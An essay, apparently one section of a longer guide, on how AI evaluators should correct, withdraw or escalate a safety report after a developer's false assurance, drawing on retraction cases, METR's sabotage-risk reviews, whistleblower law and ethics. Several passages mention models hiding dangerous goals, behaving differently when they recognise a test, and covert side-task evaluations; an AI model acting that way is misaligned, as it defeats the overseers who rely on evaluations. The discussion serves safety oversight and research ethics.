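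*Correcting the scholarly record, and dispelling myths around corrections* (Flintoft and McNamara, 2023) explains that editors typically issue a retraction or an expression of concern, rather than a correction, when an error makes the main findings unreliable. People may still be tempted to choose a correction because it sounds milder. A change of scientific opinion doesn't call for a correction. ICMJE reserves corrections for errors of fact that somebody should have recognised at the time of publication, and does not count evolving methods as errors. If researchers discover next year that chains of thought are worse evidence than everyone supposed, the invented team will not have to correct its report for that reason. B was a plain error of fact. The team could hardly have recognised it, but this affects only how much blame the team deserves.

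The invented team's current situation partly fits two rows of the table, expression of concern and retraction. The team doesn't know whether the model is dangerous, which might suggest an expression of concern. But COPE's test for a retraction is whether readers can rely on the findings, and they can't rely on the overall conclusion. A journal would normally retract the whole article, but the team publishes its own report, so it can withdraw just the findings that are no longer supported.

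Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that editors should publish an expression of concern if resolving a credible concern will take several months, and should not delay a retraction because authors are uncooperative. Andrew Grey of the University of Auckland, whose work has led to many retractions, told Retraction Watch that the advice on timing was still too vague and that a notice should appear within a few weeks of the decision.

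The team should keep the earlier version of the report on its website when it posts the corrected one. Under ICMJE's rules, as EditFast's *Corrections, retractions, and expressions of concern* summarises them, the earlier version should carry a prominent note that a newer one exists. If the team simply replaces the file, people who have already cited the report can't find out what changed.

Journals often fall short of all this. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* identified 243 problematic articles in research on a type of stroke. By the end of July 2025, publishers had corrected 55 of them and retracted 19, and most of the others carried no notice. In one case the publisher quietly replaced an image and added a notice months later, after the researchers complained. Readers therefore can't take the lack of a notice as a sign that a result is sound.

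### The Surgisphere retraction

On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet*, a medical journal, published a study of about 96,000 patients in hospital with Covid-19. Mandeep Mehra, Sapan Desai, Frank Ruschitzka and Amit Patel reported that patients who took the malaria drugs chloroquine or hydroxychloroquine were more likely to die. Three days later, the World Health Organization announced a pause in its own trial of hydroxychloroquine. Surgisphere, a company that Desai ran, supplied the data and claimed to have gathered them from 671 hospitals.

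Outsiders soon noticed that the study counted more deaths in Australia than the country had officially recorded. *The Lancet* published a correction, which said that Surgisphere had assigned one hospital to the wrong continent and that the findings were unaffected. By then more than a hundred researchers had signed an open letter asking for an independent check of the data. In early June *The Lancet* issued an expression of concern. The *New England Journal of Medicine* did the same for an earlier paper that used Surgisphere's data.

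Desai's co-authors had relied on him for the data, which Surgisphere had collected, and he had done the statistical analysis. Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel now arranged, with Desai's consent, for independent reviewers to examine the database. Surgisphere refused to hand over the full dataset, saying this would break its agreements with clients. On 4 June the three retracted the study without Desai because they could no longer vouch for the data. The other paper was retracted by its authors the same day. According to their notice, not all of them had been able to see the raw data.

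Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel retracted the *Lancet* study because they no longer had a reason to believe the data, even though they had not shown that the data were false. The invented team has slightly stronger grounds to act, since the developer has confirmed that B was false. The *Lancet* case also bears on the objection that whoever supplied the false information should correct it alone, because the retraction might have taken much longer if the co-authors had left it to Desai.

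The correction about Australia fixed one figure without addressing what the error implied about the rest of the database. The invented team would make the same mistake if it corrected only its sentence about training.

The co-authors acted quickly by the standards of medical publishing, but in the meantime the World Health Organization had interrupted its trial for more than a week. ICMJE (2026) has since added to its recommendations a section on authors' access to data.

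### METR's two reviews of the Opus 4.6 risk report

An evaluator may also have to revise a judgement because a developer has improved the document under review. On 11 February 2026 Anthropic gave METR a report arguing that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points and sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the February version, and METR published a second review of the March version under the same title.

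The second review is mostly the first with some objections taken out. METR removed two significant issues, six minor ones and one that private correspondence had already largely settled. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had looked for the origin of dangerous goals mainly in reinforcement learning, although other stages of training could also produce them. The other was that Anthropic had not made clear, ideally in a testable form, what abilities a model would need for sabotage.

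METR changed its judgement on one of Anthropic's four main claims, moving from mostly agreeing to agreeing that Anthropic's current training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own. It remained unsure whether Opus 4.6 could hide such goals from Anthropic's tests, partly because a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. METR agreed with the overall conclusion both times, but said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Readers therefore know that news of such an incident should make them doubt the conclusion.

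METR still had some objections after the revision. Anthropic had written that none of 16 staff members thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five of them had at first said that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. It wanted better evidence than a survey of this size, and asked Anthropic to extend its monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10 per cent of use to nearly all of it.

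Anthropic also told METR privately that its own SHADE-Arena tests of covert side tasks had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at such tasks than Anthropic had reported. This correction made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

METR published both reviews, each with a list of the removed issues, and advised readers to use the one from February. Anthropic's public report did not yet include the March changes, so readers who had only the second review would have missed objections that still applied to that report. An evaluator who issues a new version of a review should say which version of the developer's document it covers and keep the old review available.

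### Public reaction and the next disclosure

If the team's notice leads to hostile headlines, staff at this developer and others may answer researchers' questions less freely or look less hard for errors. Researchers have the same incentive to keep quiet about errors in their own work. Negm et al. (2025) observe that retractions often damage reputations even though they are meant to correct the literature.

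The public's reaction to honest disclosure matters mainly in comparison with its reaction to concealment. Suppose outsiders would discover one in five of the errors a developer hides. A developer that cared only about its reputation would then disclose an error only if the reaction to disclosure was less than a fifth as severe as the reaction to a cover-up. If outsiders would discover half of the hidden errors, the reaction to disclosure would only need to be less than half as severe. Critics can therefore encourage disclosure by being gentler with developers that report their own errors and harsher with those that hide them, but not by being gentle with everyone. Evaluators can encourage it by getting better at finding errors.

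There is little evidence on how strongly criticism deters developers from disclosing errors. Redwood Research's severe criticism of Anthropic did not deter OpenAI from disclosing its own scoring error, but that is only one example, and nobody can count the errors that developers have not disclosed.

Even if the effect is strong, it doesn't justify silence towards the board and the bank. The bank would bear a risk it didn't know about so that future evaluators might get franker answers. Those answers would also be less useful, because an evaluator who had promised not to pass on bad news couldn't use them to protect anyone. Evaluators can keep an explanation private if it resolves a concern. METR, for example, dropped several objections after explanations from Anthropic that it did not publish, and marked where it had done so. But evaluators have to disclose any fact that would change a reader's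 decision.

The team can adjust the wording of its correction. It can show the developer a draft, ask for factual corrections within two days, and give the developer credit where that is accurate. "The developer misled us about its training" would suggest intent, and the team has no evidence of that. The team could instead write, "The developer told us, incorrectly, that no grader had scored the chain of thought. The developer confirmed the error within two days of our asking."

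## Going further when the developer will not correct it

Suppose the developer in the invented case answers on day 5 that the scoring was too limited to matter. It refuses to warn its customers and keeps citing the team's report. It also reminds the team that their contract lets the developer review anything based on confidential information, so the team is no longer sure it may publish its planned notice. Assurance B began as an honest mistake, but the developer now knowingly lets people rely on it.

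The team may withdraw its support for the conclusion simply because it no longer believes it. It can also reveal the facts that the developer is keeping from its customers, but this needs much more justification, because the team would be breaking a promise of secrecy and could do real damage if it has misunderstood something. Before revealing anything, it should normally go to the people inside the company who could fix the problem.

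### From the project lead to the public

The team starts with the project lead at the developer, who may be able to settle the matter in a day by checking the training logs and approving a correction. Asking her has little downside apart from the delay. The team should write down the sentence it wants corrected and the date by which it needs an answer. It can take the request further if she refuses, lets the date pass or has no authority over what the developer tells customers.

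Senior safety staff can overrule the lead. They are also more likely to know which other documents repeat the false statement, and they can order the specially trained copy of the model that the re-test requires. The team may lose the lead's goodwill by going over her head, and an employee who does so becomes known as the person who complained. The next step is justified if senior staff decide to let the statement stand, or agree to correct it and then don't.

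The board approved the release partly because of the team's report, so it has relied on the same false statement as the customers. It can order a correction or suspend the release. But managers will probably see a letter to the board as an attack, and directors may just ask those managers whether to worry, so the team should send the contact's written confirmation with a one-page explanation.

The developer's own staff may have a formal route to the board. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel for employees who deal with the most serious risks. The developer must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any director accused in the report. A quarter is a long time to wait while a bank is using the model.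 The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that companies can probably work out who sent an anonymous report, especially if only a few employees can use the channel.

If the board refuses or can't act in time, the team can report a specific danger or breach of the law to a regulator. A regulator may be able to demand documents that the team can't see, and it can receive secrets without publishing them. The team should expect to lose access to the developer's next model, and the investigation may take months and may achieve nothing. According to the Institute for Law & AI, California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene over an AI risk unless someone has broken the law.

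A public statement reaches customers whom only the developer can identify, but the team can't take it back. If the team has misread the evidence, the statement will frighten customers and damage the reputations of people who did nothing wrong. The team should make the developer's information public only if people are still relying on the false statement and no narrower warning would reach them. Even then, it should publish only what those people need to protect themselves.

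The team may skip a step if people are in immediate danger, if asking would give somebody a chance to destroy evidence, or if the person it would ask is the one hiding the facts. None of these applies so far in the invented case, since the team has already warned the bank.

Employees who go further can lose a great deal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by leaving OpenAI in 2024 without signing a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right,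 and Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty itself sends a message to everyone still working there.

### What a confidentiality agreement leaves open

METR was unusually clear about its limits when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. It worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the reviewers would check only for confidential information and would not judge METR's conclusions. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review, but it told readers that OpenAI "would have had the legal right" to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. Readers should therefore not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

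An informal understanding of this kind is most useful when the developer has no reason to object. If the two sides fall out, the developer's lawyers will look at the contract. Suppose the invented team's contract gives the developer the same right, and the team wants to publish three sentences:

- "We read 500 chains of thought and found no plan to sabotage anything."
- "We no longer stand by our overall conclusion."
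- "A grader scored some of the model's chains of thought in training."

The first sentence states the team's own result, which is already public. The last states the developer's information. The second is harder to classify. It reveals nothing the developer said, but the developer could argue that it depends on confidential information, because only that information changed the team's mind. A lawyer would have to read the exact wording. The team's position would be stronger if the contract had dealt with withdrawals in advance.

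Even if the developer successfully argues that confidentiality bars the team from publishing a correction, that duty doesn't normally oblige anyone to say something she believes is false. The team can stop presenting the report at meetings and refuse to let the developer use the team's name in new documents. If a customer asks whether the report still holds, the team can answer that it cannot confirm the conclusion.

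Researchers have good reasons to take the promise of secrecy seriously. METR thinks it valuable for developers to be able to share technical details in confidence, and it calls their review of evaluators' reports for accidental leaks "very reasonable". Leaks, like hostile headlines, would also make developers less frank with evaluators. But the promise exists to protect trade secrets and security. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that graders read some of their models' reasoning, so it's hard to believe that admitting the same thing would do a developer much commercial harm. Its main reason for keeping this secret would be that customers might act on it.

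The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from liability under trade secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This protection doesn't cover giving the secret to a newspaper, and it doesn't clearly protect an evaluator from a claim for breach of contract.

### Leaving quietly, and what readers make of silence

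For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR negotiated more freedom. The four participating companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information. But a company could leave the exercise silently, for any reason, any time before approving the use of its non-public information. Companies could also redact such information, and METR drew attention only to redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions.

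METR admitted that it depends on good relationships with companies, and that this influenced the silent exit option and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It still stood by its conclusions.

The exit option may have been necessary to get the companies to take part, but it keeps readers from knowing how many bad results they are missing. Suppose an evaluator examines ten companies, finds something alarming at three, and those three withdraw. Readers will see seven reassuring reports and may think that alarming findings are rare, when the real rate was three in ten. They also can't infer much from a particular company's absence, because the evaluator may never have invited it. They could infer more if the evaluator published the list of invited companies at the start.

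An evaluator can also leave quietly. This does less harm before she publishes, because nobody can be relying on her findings yet. The hypothetical team has already published, so if it left quietly, the developer could keep quoting its report.

### The codes of engineers, computing professionals and lawyers

The American National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has the most direct rule. Under its *Code of Ethics for Engineers*, an engineer whose judgement is overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property must notify her employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". She must normally keep a client's information confidential, except where the law or the code authorises or requires disclosure. If a client insists that she sign plans that don't meet engineering standards, she must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project.

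The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is more cautious in its *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* (2018). The ACM code requires computing professionals to report signs of risk that might result in harm. If leaders do nothing, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle, but professionals should first assess the situation carefully, since a misguided report can also do harm. They may disclose confidential information that is evidence of a breach of the law or the code, but only to appropriate authorities. The code therefore supports going to a regulator more than going to the press.

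A method lawyers use suits the invented team particularly well. Under the American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, a lawyer who learns that her client is using her work to commit a fraud must stop helping, which usually means withdrawing. According to the association's commentary, withdrawal may not be enough, because people may still be relying on a document she wrote. She may then need to give notice that she has withdrawn and disown the document, which lawyers call a "noisy withdrawal". She doesn't explain what her client told her, but the recipients know that they must make their own enquiries.

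The invented team could send a notice of the same kind:

> We have ended our work with this developer. We no longer stand by the overall conclusion of our report, and nobody should rely on it.

A notice like this is cruder than the corrections the team would prefer to publish, because it doesn't tell the bank what to check and readers may imagine something worse than the truth. An auditor whose client refuses to cooperate may similarly leave out the details. The model rules also allow a lawyer to reveal confidences to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm, and in some cases to prevent or repair serious financial harm from a client's fraud that her services helped bring about.

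None of these codes binds AI researchers as such. NSPE's code applies to its members, though American states enforce similar rules against licensed engineers. The ACM can expel a member who breaks its code, but a researcher doesn't need to be a member to work. The model rules bind lawyers only in the form each state adopts. An AI researcher can still choose to follow these codes, or an evaluation organisation can write them into its staff contracts.

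Governor Newsom signed two laws regulating some AI auditors in California on 9 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. They must be independent, describe the limits of each audit and keep their records for at least ten years. Mondaq lists no duty for them to warn outsiders when a company refuses to correct a false statement.

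### The law in December 2026

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It forbids them to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. The ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

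In the invented case, the contact could argue that she gave assurance B in good faith, although she should perhaps have asked the engineers first. The developer could hardly argue the same if it repeated B after learning the truth, so its refusal to correct the record may change its legal position. The law applies to "making" a statement and isn't expressly limited to published ones, so it might cover a false answer to an evaluator.

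A report would still have to concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A hidden fault in one bank's payment software might not qualify.

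SB 53 protects two groups of employees. Those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents may report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. Other employees may report legal violations under California's general rules. Employees in either group may report to the Attorney General or to somebody inside the company with the authority to deal with the problem. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

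The Institute for Law & AI points out that the law protects neither contractors nor outside evaluators, and that it doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure, even if danger is imminent. The state can fine a developer at most $10,000 for retaliation. An outside evaluator, like any member of the public, can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. But the developer can then end her access and sue her for breach of contract.

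New York's RAISE Act is similar but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York's older whistleblower law applies to all industries and is broader than California's. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it covers contractors and reports of danger to public health or safety, including significant harm to a single person. The state's Attorney General has also opened a confidential portal for people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* predicts that both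 employees and contractors will use it.

No comprehensive federal law on AI exists (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report certain dangers or breaches of federal law. He tried to speed it through in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Unless the Senate and the House pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. The Legal 500 also mentions the False Claims Act, which lets a person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it. That could matter if a developer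 used a false safety claim to win a federal contract.

Congress could also weaken the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would bar states from imposing duties on developers about risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive, but her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

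Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to fine the provider of a general-purpose model for intentionally or negligently giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. The fine can be up to 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A false answer to a private evaluator doesn't trigger this fine. But if the Commission formally asked the invented developer for its safety evidence, and the developer supplied the old report as though it were still sound, it would run a serious risk of being fined.

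The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since the same date. Digital Magazin's *Whistleblower & KI-Sicherheit* notes that it protects contractors and suppliers as well as employees, but that a researcher with no contractual tie to the company doesn't automatically get the same protection. The directive also doesn't protect anyone who breaks into a computer system to get evidence. A person who qualifies can go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if she reasonably believes the public interest is in imminent or obvious danger. She can't be punished under a confidentiality agreement for a disclosure she had reasonable grounds to think necessary.

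| Law | Position in December 2026 | Contractors | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and California's general law | In force | Not covered | Not covered |
| New York's general whistleblower law | In force | Individuals covered | Unclear unless they work for the developer as contractors |
| EU whistleblower directive | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 | Covered | Probably covered if they work under a contract; otherwise doubtful |
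| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending | Would cover individuals | Unclear unless they are independent contractors |

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, which helps to keep it independent. But as the last column shows, several of these laws protect people because they work for the company, so an evaluator who stays independent of the company may have less protection.

### When whistleblowing becomes a duty

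The law more often covers what the team may do than what it ought to do. Philosophers have two main accounts of when a person is morally required to blow the whistle, and the two lead to different conclusions in the invented case.

Richard De George developed his account in a 1981 article about the Ford Pinto, a car with a dangerously placed fuel tank. He thought that an employee is *permitted* to go public if three conditions are met:

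1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. She has reported the threat to her immediate superior.
3. She has got no satisfaction there and has exhausted the other channels inside the company, including the board.

She is *required* to go public only if two more are met:

4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right about the danger.
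5. She has good reason to think that going public will prevent the harm.

De George wanted to prevent harm without asking too much of whistleblowers, who often suffer badly. He didn't think morality could demand this of them if they had weak evidence or little chance of success.

The invented team meets the second and third conditions once the board has refused. The first is doubtful, because De George wrote about products that *will* do harm, and the team puts the chance that the model has a dangerous tendency at only 7.2 per cent. Still, a small chance of a very large harm may be serious enough to justify a warning. The team doesn't meet the fourth condition, because it can prove that assurance B was false but not that the model is dangerous. The fifth may hold, since customers who heard the news could add human review. On De George's account, then, the team is at most permitted to reveal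 what it knows.

This seems too lenient, since the team's own report keeps customers confident. Michael Davis argued in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that theories like De George's don't fit many real cases. Whistleblowers often reveal wrongs that have nothing to do with physical harm, and they often fail to prevent harm. For example, after the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded, the engineer Roger Boisjoly testified about the decision to launch it. His testimony could not save the crew, but if he had kept quiet, he would have been helping his employer hide what had happened.

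Davis based the duty on *complicity*, which means taking part in somebody else's wrongdoing. He thought that a person must reveal what she knows if:

1. her information comes from her work for an organisation;
2. she is a voluntary member of it;
3. she believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing;
4. she believes that her work will contribute to the wrong if she doesn't speak up;
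5. she is justified in both beliefs; and
6. both beliefs are true.

A researcher doesn't need to show that anyone will get hurt, or that speaking up will work. In the invented case, the developer knowingly misleads its customers about the evidence for the model's safety, which is wrong even if the model turns out to be harmless. The team contributes directly to that wrong, because the developer is using the team's report to mislead them. Only the membership condition fits awkwardly, since the team doesn't belong to the developer. But that condition is there to exclude people who had no choice about taking part, and the team chose to do the work and put its name on the result.

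This account also explains when the duty begins. On day 0 the developer had made a mistake but, as far as the team knew, had done nothing wrong, so Davis's conditions didn't apply. They began to apply when the developer learned the truth and kept citing the report.

Davis's account has its own weakness. Suppose a member of the team is sent documents by mistake, and they prove that another of the developer's products, which she has never worked on, is about to cause a serious accident. She isn't complicit, so Davis's conditions don't require her to say anything, while De George's might. Davis could reply that she has an ordinary duty to help people in danger and that his theory is only about whistleblowing. That's a fair reply, but it means his theory doesn't cover everything a researcher owes. The reply also leaves open how serious a wrong has to be before a person must risk her career.

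For the invented team, it seems best to use each account for a different decision. Complicity is a good reason to withdraw the report, because the team contributes to the wrong mainly by having its name on the conclusion, and publicly disowning that conclusion largely ends its contribution. Whether the team should also reveal that a grader scored the chain of thought depends more on De George's questions about harm, evidence and the chance of success. The case for breaking confidence is fairly weak because the bank has already been warned. It would become much stronger if the access logs showed that the model could also change the developer's code unsupervised, and the developer hid that as well.

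### Staying or leaving

Suppose someone on the developer's safety staff agrees with the team. Her manager has told her to write the next safety document, which will cite the withdrawn conclusion. She has to decide whether to stay.

A researcher who leaves loses access to the training logs and the chance to argue at the next meeting. Her replacement may not know what to look for. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman observed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave a declining organisation, although they would have complained most effectively if they had stayed. An evaluation organisation faces a similar problem, because a developer that loses a strict evaluator can look for a more accommodating one.

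But it's easy to overestimate one's influence, and almost anyone who wants to keep a job can tell herself that she does more good by staying. Hirschman also described how officials who doubted the Vietnam War stayed in the American government, where colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters whose objections were predictable and could be ignored. The safety researcher should therefore ask what her objections have changed over the past year. She has good evidence that staying is useful if, for example, she delayed two releases and got a faulty test replaced, but not if managers always listen politely and then do what they had planned.

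She also needs to consider how much her presence supports the false claim. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), argue that complicity is a matter of degree and depends on, among other things, how bad the wrong is, how much a person contributes to it and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A researcher who works on unrelated tests contributes very little to the misleading document, while one who writes it, or whose name the company uses to reassure customers, contributes a great deal. Writing a sentence she knows is false is dishonest, even if staying would give her more influence later.

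She can refuse to write the sentence without resigning. She can ask for other work, put her objection on record and tell her manager that she will leave if the company hasn't corrected the document by a particular date. Hirschman thought that a credible threat to leave makes complaints more effective, so she may have more influence before she resigns than afterwards, but only if she is prepared to leave.

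If she resigns, she should ask the company in writing to take her name off any document she no longer believes, since leaving won't undo what she has already written. She should get legal advice about what she may tell people who relied on those documents, and again before she signs anything in exchange for severance pay. The Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says that AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourages even disclosures to the federal government. If she signs such an agreement, she may lose much of her freedom to speak outside the company just as she gives up her influence inside it.

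## Judging how much should have been checked, and arranging the next study

The researchers in the invented case published a false statement because they trusted what the developer's contact told them. They now have to decide whether they should have asked her more before relying on her, and what to ask the next developer.

### When ignorance is an excuse

People usually accept "I was misinformed" as an excuse unless the speaker should have known better. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith describes a doctor who blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen. He hasn't read the latest issue of his medical journal, so he doesn't know that high concentrations are dangerous. His ignorance would excuse him if nobody had yet discovered the danger, but it doesn't here because it came from an earlier failure to inquire, for which he was to blame. Smith found it harder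 to say whether he deserves blame for the injury as well as for the unread journal. A colleague who skipped the same issue but had no premature patients that week was just as careless.

Gideon Rosen argues in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) that this kind of blame is very hard to trace. Suppose the invented team never asked the contact where her answer came from. The team didn't think it was doing anything wrong, so we have to look for an earlier failure, perhaps a poor checklist. But it thought the checklist was adequate, so we have to go back another step and ask whether it should have known better. According to Rosen, the search ends in blame only if we find a moment when somebody did what she knew at the time to be wrong. We seldom know enough about other people's thoughts to be sure there was such a moment, so he concludes that we should seldom be confident in blaming them.

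William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that a person can be to blame without ever having knowingly done wrong, if she stays ignorant through laziness, overconfidence or contempt for criticism and we could reasonably have expected her to do better. George Sher goes further in *Who Knew?* (2009), where he holds that a person can be responsible for overlooking something anyone in her position should have noticed, if the lapse comes from her own character and habits of attention. Rosen could answer that both blame people for traits they may never have chosen.

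Alexander Guerrero's reply in *Don't Know, Don't Kill* (2007) suits evaluators better. He points out that people often know they don't know something, and argues that how hard they must try to find out depends on what is morally at stake. An evaluator who writes "not independently verified" beside an assurance knows that it may be false, so she can't later say the possibility never occurred to her.

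Evaluators can also avoid much of Rosen's difficulty by writing down, before a study starts, what they will check. Anyone who then skips a step on her list knows she is skipping it. Without a list, people have to reconstruct years later what she should have thought to check.

### How much checking a researcher owes

A check is worth making if the burden of making it is less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. That expected harm is the chance that the assurance is false, times the chance that the check would reveal this, times the harm that would follow if nobody noticed. The American judge Learned Hand used a similar rule in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. He held that an owner is negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the damage.

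The table uses the earlier estimates that an unknown developer's assurance has a 7.6 per cent chance of being false, rising to about 24 per cent after one false statement. The sums of money are invented, and the table assumes that the check would reveal a false assurance 80 per cent of the time.

| Situation | Chance of falsehood | Harm if unnoticed | Cost of the check | Expected saving | Worth checking? |
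|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | 7.6% | $20,000 | $2,000 | $1,216 | No |
| High stakes | 7.6% | $1,000,000 | $2,000 | $60,800 | Yes |
| Low stakes, with a warning sign | 24% | $20,000 | $2,000 | $3,840 | Yes |
| Low stakes, with an easy check | 7.6% | $20,000 | $50 | $1,216 | Yes |

The checking a researcher owes therefore grows with the stakes, the warning signs and the ease of the check. Nobody can put real numbers on most of this, and money is a crude measure of a death. The calculation also leaves out who bears the losses. A developer may save two days by refusing a check while the bank carries the risk, so the evaluator has to count the bank's losses as well as her own time and expenses. If she can't make a check, she isn't at fault, but she still has to tell readers that nobody made it.

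The stakes were high for the invented team because its whole conclusion depended on assurance B. Anthropic and OpenAI had also both disclosed accidental scoring of chains of thought, which was a general warning sign. The team had no access to the training logs, so it had no duty to inspect them. But it could have sent one more message asking whether the contact had checked with the engineers. It deserves some blame for not asking, though much less than if it had ignored a specific doubt about this model.

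### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Escaped fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the accident for the British government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

A few years before the accident, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case, a documented argument that the aircraft was safe enough to use. Its staff were supposed to identify each hazard, judge how serious it was and show how the Air Force was controlling it. They left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and about 30 per cent "unclassified". One of the unfinished entries covered the risk of fire from the hot pipe.

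At meetings in 2004, BAE Systems presented the work to the Ministry of Defence project team that was its customer and to QinetiQ, the team's independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems gave them the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open. QinetiQ then supported the safety case, although its staff had not read BAE Systems' reports.

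QinetiQ could have asked how many hazards were still open, and it could have read the reports, which recorded the unfinished work. Neither check required special access, and the lives of every crew were at stake. Although QinetiQ had been misled, Haddon-Cave called its approach "fundamentally lax and compliant". He criticised it for sending an inadequately briefed representative to the decisive handover meeting and for never settling its own role.

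Haddon-Cave held BAE Systems and the project team each substantially responsible for the failure of the safety case, and QinetiQ partly responsible. The project team had handed the task to a fairly junior person and approved the work without checking it. It later classified the risk of fire from the pipe as tolerable. Haddon-Cave also criticised ten people by name, and blamed years of cuts and reorganisation for distracting the ministry from safety.

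People in all three organisations assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown for 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork, and each could suppose that someone else had examined it properly. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake with a model that customers have used for months without trouble.

### The Grenfell Tower certificates

On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. The flames spread up the outside through combustible cladding and insulation installed during a recent refurbishment. In its final report, published in September 2024, the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold these products. It also examined why the bodies that tested and certified the products had not stopped the dishonesty.

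The cladding came from Arconic, which sold panels that builders could rivet flat or fold into hanging boxes called cassettes. In a 2004 test, the cassettes burned much more dangerously than the riveted panels. Arconic did not give this result to the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private body that certifies building products. In 2008 the BBA issued a certificate that covered both types, although it had seen fire results only for riveted panels. The BBA could have noticed that a cassette test was missing and asked for one without suspecting Arconic of lying. It later asked Arconic for newer test information but did not insist on getting it.

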